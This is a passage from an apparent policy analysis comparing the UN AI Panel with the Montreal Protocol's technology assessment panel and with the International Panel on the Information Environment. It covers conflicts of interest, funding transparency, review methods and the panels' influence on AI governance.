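A newer dispute involves PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated compounds that includes some substitutes for controlled chemicals. TEAP told delegates in 2026 that the popular label "forever chemicals" wrongly implied that all PFAS did long-term harm, and it called for regulators to align their approaches. When the EU questioned it, TEAP insisted that it was always "policy neutral". The advice may be sound, since a broad ban could remove substitutes that the treaty needs, but it also suits the companies that sell them. Disclosing interests does little to address this sort of bias, which can affect a whole profession. The better safeguard is to have enough members whose work does not depend on fluorinated chemicals.

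TEAP's record suggests that the UN AI Panel can defend having members from large American technology firms if it has strong rules and a good mix of industries. Ozone experts came from companies that made the chemicals, companies that bought them and companies that hoped to sell substitutes, so their interests often clashed. Four people from large technology firms are less likely to check one another. An AI panel could recruit industry experts from insurers, hospitals, security companies and other businesses that suffer when AI systems fail.

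Tucker and colleagues propose a remedy similar to TEAP's rules, but they draw on other bodies. They compare the European Medicines Agency, the World Health Organization and the IPCC. The Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and a standing IPCC committee reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing the full declaration of each UN AI Panel member. They also want to know how much each funder gave the Panel and on what conditions. The Panel has named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders but has not disclosed the amounts.

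The UN AI Panel's preliminary report relies on developers' benchmark scores and on forecasts, such as how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel does not explain how it corrects for the source of such evidence, and this objection would stand even if the four industry members resigned. Ozone assessments have a partial correction built in, because one panel uses industrial data, another uses atmospheric data, and the treaty's parties can compare the results. The UN AI Panel could imitate this by having separate groups assess developers' claims and independent evidence, and by publishing any gap between the two.

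### An overworked panel of volunteers

The experts on TEAP and its committees are unpaid and produce up to 18 reports a year. Many are approaching retirement. The secretariat pays travel costs for experts from developing countries, but usually not for others, who have told the parties that their governments are reluctant to pay. The lack of travel funding could make the panel more dependent on industry, since a company with an interest in the outcome is more likely than a university to fund an employee's trip.

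The parties have been discussing a reorganisation of TEAP's committees for several years. The remit of the medical and chemicals committee had grown very wide, and in July 2025 TEAP offered two options: keep the committee together, with formal subgroups and a fourth co-chair, or split it in two. The parties put off the decision that November. When they returned to the subject in July 2026, the United States asked about TEAP's method, and TEAP admitted that there might have been some bias in asking committees whether they themselves needed restructuring.

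At their November 2026 meeting, the parties finally agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee. They also cut the foam and methyl bromide committees' regular reporting to once every two years, unless the parties need more, and reduced the number of some in-person meetings. The changes are modest for such a long discussion, but they show that a treaty body can reduce its demands on experts as well as add to them. The UN AI Panel has far fewer people and may need to learn quickly how to reduce such demands.

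### How far the analogy goes

People who write about AI have taken very little from the Montreal Protocol panels beyond the name of the atmospheric panel. The case for learning from TEAP's procedures therefore rests on the panels' own record, and the panels worked in unusually favourable conditions.

The ozone panels advise on a limited set of chemicals that instruments can detect anywhere in the world, whereas AI's effects range from job losses to cyberattacks and no single measurement captures them. The availability of substitutes matters at least as much as ease of measurement. A company can often replace one refrigerant with another and sell the same refrigerator, but an AI developer that gives up a dangerous capability may also give up what its customers were paying for. Even in the ozone regime, progress slows when there is no good substitute. Aviation, for example, still relies on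 halon.

TEAP is well suited to some questions about AI, such as how securely a company can store its most capable models, what better protection would cost, and how soon it could be in place. Another is whether a developer could meet a given testing requirement without delaying a release by months. Companies have an incentive to overstate the difficulty, and a committee that includes their competitors and customers would be well placed to notice if they did. TEAP would be a poor model for deciding how much risk a society should accept, and its terms of reference exclude that question.

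The bigger difference is that no treaty commits nearly every country to specific, measurable limits on AI, although the Council of Europe has a convention on it. Without such a treaty, an AI panel can answer a technical question perfectly and there will still be no international rule to which the answer applies. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. If they do, the framework should include a clause like Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol. It would oblige governments to review their rules on a fixed schedule and to commission an expert assessment before each review, though the Protocol's four years between reviews would be far too long for AI.

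The history of the ozone treaty partly answers Roberts's objection that AI science is too immature for a formal panel. Governments signed the Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and at first they controlled only some CFCs and halons. They added more chemicals in 1990, 1992 and 1999, and brought forward many deadlines as the science and the substitutes improved. The treaty let them tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without a new round of ratification. Early assessments did not have to settle everything, because governments expected to revisit the rules.

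But the same history supports Roberts to some extent. UNEP set up a committee to coordinate ozone research in 1977, twelve years before the parties endorsed the formal panels, and the scientists agreed on what they needed to measure. AI has had only a few years of comparable international work, most of it in the International AI Safety Report. Since the UN AI Panel already exists, the question is how much should depend on its early findings. The ozone precedent supports basing provisional rules on them, if governments also set a date to reconsider those rules. It gives much less support to waiting for a consensus or basing permanent limits on the first report.

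## What does the IPIE show about a panel without governments?

Governments created the UN AI Panel, appointed its members and can end it, though they do not edit its reports. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) has no such ties to governments. It studies the systems that shape what people know and believe, including social media, search engines and, increasingly, AI.

### From a summit proposal to a Swiss charity

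Sheldon Himelfarb, then head of the non-profit PeaceTech Lab, and Philip Howard, a professor of internet studies at Oxford, proposed the IPIE at the Nobel Prize Summit in 2021. They initially called for an "intergovernmental" panel. An early statement, quoted in The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Global disinformation experts launch Int'l Panel on Information Environment*, modelled the panel on the IPCC and listed "tech leaders" among the people it would convene. The scientists who later founded the organisation did not want member states in charge or direct ties to industry.

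The IPIE (2023) announced its launch at the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington in May 2023, when it had more than 200 affiliated researchers. It registered as a charitable foundation in Zurich that year. It now has more than 500 affiliates from 75 countries and a small secretariat.

A board of trustees governs the foundation and approves its budget, according to the IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability*. Trustees serve three-year terms and need not be scientists. One is Inga Beale, who used to run the insurance market Lloyd's of London (IPIE, 2025). The chairs of the committees and scientific panels meet monthly to agree on priorities, which gives researchers a say in decisions that governments make in IPBES.

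The IPIE is funded by philanthropy, research grants and in-kind support. It names the Carnegie, Ford, Knight and Oak foundations as its largest funders and publishes every funder's share of the total, which is more than the UN AI Panel has disclosed about its own donors. It also stresses that its funding is independent of national governments. Its position on company money is less clear. All income must comply with a Funding Policy, but the IPIE's transparency page does not give the policy's terms. That page lists no technology companies among the funders and partners.

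Although the IPIE keeps companies out, some of its funding comes from a fortune made in technology. It has announced a grant for AI research from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The Omidyar Network also supports the UN AI Panel.

### How it reaches a finding

The IPIE's *Join Us* explains that academic researchers apply to become affiliates and can nominate colleagues. The organisation invites some affiliates onto scientific panels, each chaired by a senior researcher and assigned a particular problem to assess. The IPIE's *Membership Committee* describes the group that recruits affiliates across disciplines and regions and advises on panel appointments. It also consults policymakers, civil society and industry representatives. Panels are temporary, like IPBES's expert groups, but permanent committees oversee methods, ethics and membership. The IPIE can begin an assessment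 without an outside request or a plenary's approval of its scope.

The IPIE's main method is the systematic review, in which researchers set their search terms and selection rules in advance and apply the rules to every study they find. One of its first reviews, *Countermeasures for Mitigating Digital Misinformation* (2023), examined which measures social media platforms could take that are likely to reduce the impact of false or misleading content.

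The team searched two large databases for English-language, peer-reviewed papers published between November 2006 and December 2022, and had 4,798 after removing duplicates. Five researchers read the titles, abstracts and keywords and found 874 eligible papers, meaning empirical studies of misinformation on digital platforms. The team didn't have the resources to review them all, so it kept those published between January 2020 and July 2022, plus older papers with more than 11 citations, and reviewed the remaining 588.

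Of these, 359 proposed at least one countermeasure, but only 106 reported whether one had any effect. The four most popular proposals were:

| Countermeasure | Papers proposing it | Papers reporting an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective information | 129 | 41 |
| Information and media literacy | 97 | 22 |
| Content or account moderation | 67 | 17 |
| Content labelling | 51 | 27 |

According to the review, these are the most often proposed remedies, not necessarily the most effective or best tested. A companion meta-analysis, *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), tried to measure effectiveness by combining the numerical results of separate studies. It covers only labels and corrections, because too few papers had endorsed the other measures for an extensive analysis. When the IPIE (2023) published both reports that July, it announced "an emerging scientific consensus" that labels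 and corrections help people to evaluate misleading information. Labels may help people to judge a post without changing what they read. In a randomised field experiment cited in the review, credibility labels did not significantly reduce consumption of low-quality news.

A published procedure like this lets outsiders see where a finding came from and repeat the search, which they cannot do with a panel's collective judgement. The procedure suits AI less well. The team excluded grey literature, where much of the evidence on frontier models appears. The review also came out a year after its newest papers. A review of chatbots with the same cut-off of July 2022 would have missed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

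The IPIE's annual expert survey is quicker. *Trust Under Threat* (2025), the IPIE's report on that year's survey, found that 72% of 438 researchers expected the information environment to get worse, up from 54% in 2023. The Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* puts the latest figure at three in four, based on 470 experts in 71 countries. They worried more about generative AI than before, especially AI-made video, but unaccountable platforms were still their biggest concern. The surveys record what specialists in one field fear, which is useful for choosing what to assess next. They are weak evidence about how AI will develop, since people who study misinformation may know little about the technical side.

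### The panel on auditing AI

The IPIE's first scientific panel addressed global standards for AI audits. These audits examine whether a system does what its makers intend and what harm it may cause. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun of Simon Fraser University chaired the panel, which had 16 members from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, according to the IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025).

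The panel began with a literature review, published in August 2024 (IPIE, 2024). The review found that companies usually give internal auditors more access than outsiders but may restrict both. It also found that most audits took place in North America and Europe and looked for effects there. It recommended a common set of protocols that countries could adapt to local concerns.

The Global Framework for AI Audits followed on 18 December 2024, after nine months of deliberation. The IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises it as calling for auditors who are independent and highly qualified, have full access to models and data, consider effects worldwide, and publish their findings. The panel wanted audits to cover the whole supply chain, from mining rare earths to developing models. Few auditors could do all of that, and they would get full access only if developers agreed or a law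 required it.

The framework is also much more prescriptive than an IPCC report is allowed to be. The IPIE called for governments, developers and others to put it into practice. In February 2025 Howard, by then its president, declared in the IPIE's *World Leaders Must Deliver on Global Transparency Standards at Paris AI Summit* (2025) that "an unaudited AI system is a global threat". A non-governmental panel can say plainly what it thinks should happen because it has no plenary to object. But the IPIE also promises "neutral assessments", and its timing makes that promise harder to believe. It told the UN in March 2024 that audits should be central to AI governance, before its new audit panel had published anything. That panel's name included "standards for AI audits", so it was perhaps unlikely to conclude that audits matter less than other safeguards.

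Later work has covered AI's effects on particular parts of society. At the Paris summit the IPIE launched a panel on AI and economic inclusion, led by the sociologist Jen Schradie, to review research on discrimination in jobs, banking and housing. A 2025 study of 50 elections reported widespread incidents involving generative AI. The IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), based on more than 600 peer-reviewed studies, concluded that AI could help prevent conflicts but might also deepen them without safeguards. None of these projects generally assesses what frontier models can do or whether developers can control them, which is the main subject of the International AI Safety Report.

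### A vacancy the UN did not consider filled

In December 2023, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published an interim report whose proposals included an expert-led process to assess AI. The IPIE responded three months later. Its *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024) says the IPIE "is fulfilling the report's stated need for an IPCC-like body". The IPIE also offered to help the advisory body and any later organisation that member states might govern.

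The IPIE was connected to the UN advisory body through Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who sat on both that body and the IPIE's audit panel. The IPIE has also sent recommendations to the OECD, held events around the G20 and presented its surveys during UN General Assembly meetings. In the introduction to its 2025 impact report, the IPIE calls 2025 a year of "deeper influence" but gives no example of a decision it influenced.

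This shows that the IPIE has good access to officials, but it is harder to document whether they use its findings. In these announcements, the IPIE cites no public record that links a law or government decision on AI to one of its findings. Its best example of influence is on climate misinformation, where it reportedly helped found an initiative that Brazil leads and UNESCO manages. Newspapers have been more receptive, and the IPIE lists coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*.

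The General Assembly created a new panel in August 2025, the clearest sign that governments did not think the IPIE already filled the IPCC's role for AI. The UN (2026) called that panel's preliminary report "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The IPIE had by then been publishing global, independent assessments for three years, though on a narrower range of AI issues. Scientists can do much of the IPCC's work without states, but they cannot give themselves its role, which depends partly on governments having agreed to listen.

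### Would state backing open the companies' files?

In the month the IPIE launched, Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens, Zeynep Tufekci and others argued in *Nature* for an intergovernmental panel to synthesise the evidence on information technologies, the kind of body the IPIE's founders had decided against. An excerpt in the Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* explains why they thought member states mattered. Such a panel could identify where companies disclose too little for researchers to learn much, and could "motivate regulators to enact policy" that requires more transparency, accountability and auditing.

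They start their argument with the restricted access to data that sets this field apart from climate science and ecology. Studying how a recommendation algorithm affects its users, or how people use a chatbot, usually requires records that only the company has.

The IPIE's own work supports this diagnosis. *Countermeasures for Mitigating Digital Misinformation* reports that some platforms make data very hard to collect and others actively deter researchers, and it lists data access among the possible reasons why so few papers tested their proposals. The IPIE has asked for "genuine scientific access" to platform data and for legal protection for academics and journalists who audit AI systems, but it has little power to secure either.

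It is less certain that an intergovernmental panel would get the data. The IPCC and IPBES have no power to demand records from companies, and the ozone panels could not make a government inspect its factories. Legislators can compel companies to share data. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, obliges very large platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data, and no global scientific panel was needed to pass it. State backing would help indirectly, because the panel could give a list of missing data to governments that had asked for it and could legislate. But this depends on governments wanting to confront the companies, and some governments are competing to host them.

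Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries for confidential company data and thought government AI safety institutes were well placed to fill that role. They also mentioned ways to encourage accurate disclosure, such as reporting requirements and legal safe harbours. Both would require a government to act, though an independent body could still write the assessment.

Technology companies control the data and may face regulation based on research into their products. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, Bak-Coleman and others point out that these companies are also a major source of funding for that research. The paper argues that existing safeguards need strengthening and that science will need some entirely new ones.

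This is awkward for the IPIE, whose main safeguard is its independence, because a panel that takes no money from companies can still review studies they paid for. The 2023 misinformation review coded each paper for its methods, its proposed countermeasures and how it measured them, but not for who funded it. An AI panel could record funding with little extra work, then report in its summary whether company-funded and independent studies reach different conclusions.

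### What independence costs

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The IPIE was not among them, but the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, is a reasonable stand-in for it. "Robustness" here means the ability to keep working through political or commercial disputes without being distorted by them.

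| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues presented the scores as initial indications. They doubted the Council's competence because it would need outside money for a project of this size, had only recently expanded its work on AI, and might have less leverage with companies than government bodies do. They gave it a strong score for independence, but warned that an organisation funded project by project may become sensitive to its funders' wishes, and suggested mixing government and philanthropic money to reduce that risk.

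The IPIE's row would probably be similar. Its ability to complete large reviews is less doubtful, because it has done so, but it has little record on the technical risks of frontier models. It plans its budget five years ahead, which should protect it from sudden changes, yet grants for particular subjects still influence what it studies. No government can delay its reports or damage it by withdrawing, as the United States did to IPBES, but a few foundations could do as much harm by changing their priorities.

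The IPIE's membership is more inclusive than the evidence in its misinformation review. Its affiliates come from 75 countries, but the review covered only papers in English, and American research dominated them. A panel can recruit reviewers from more countries and still miss research from those countries if the databases it searches don't include it.

A panel could advise a treaty body and still have little influence. The Science Council's Antarctic research committee advises the Antarctic Treaty System, and Pouget and colleagues consider its findings on climate change robust, but governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

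Pouget and colleagues also note that an outside report can influence the UN without any formal link if it is good enough. They cite the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change. But the British government had commissioned that review, so at least one government was waiting to read it. The IPIE could seek the same advantage for its work on AI by inviting governments, or the UN AI Panel, to request particular reviews. It would keep its independence as long as they did not pay for the reviews or edit them.
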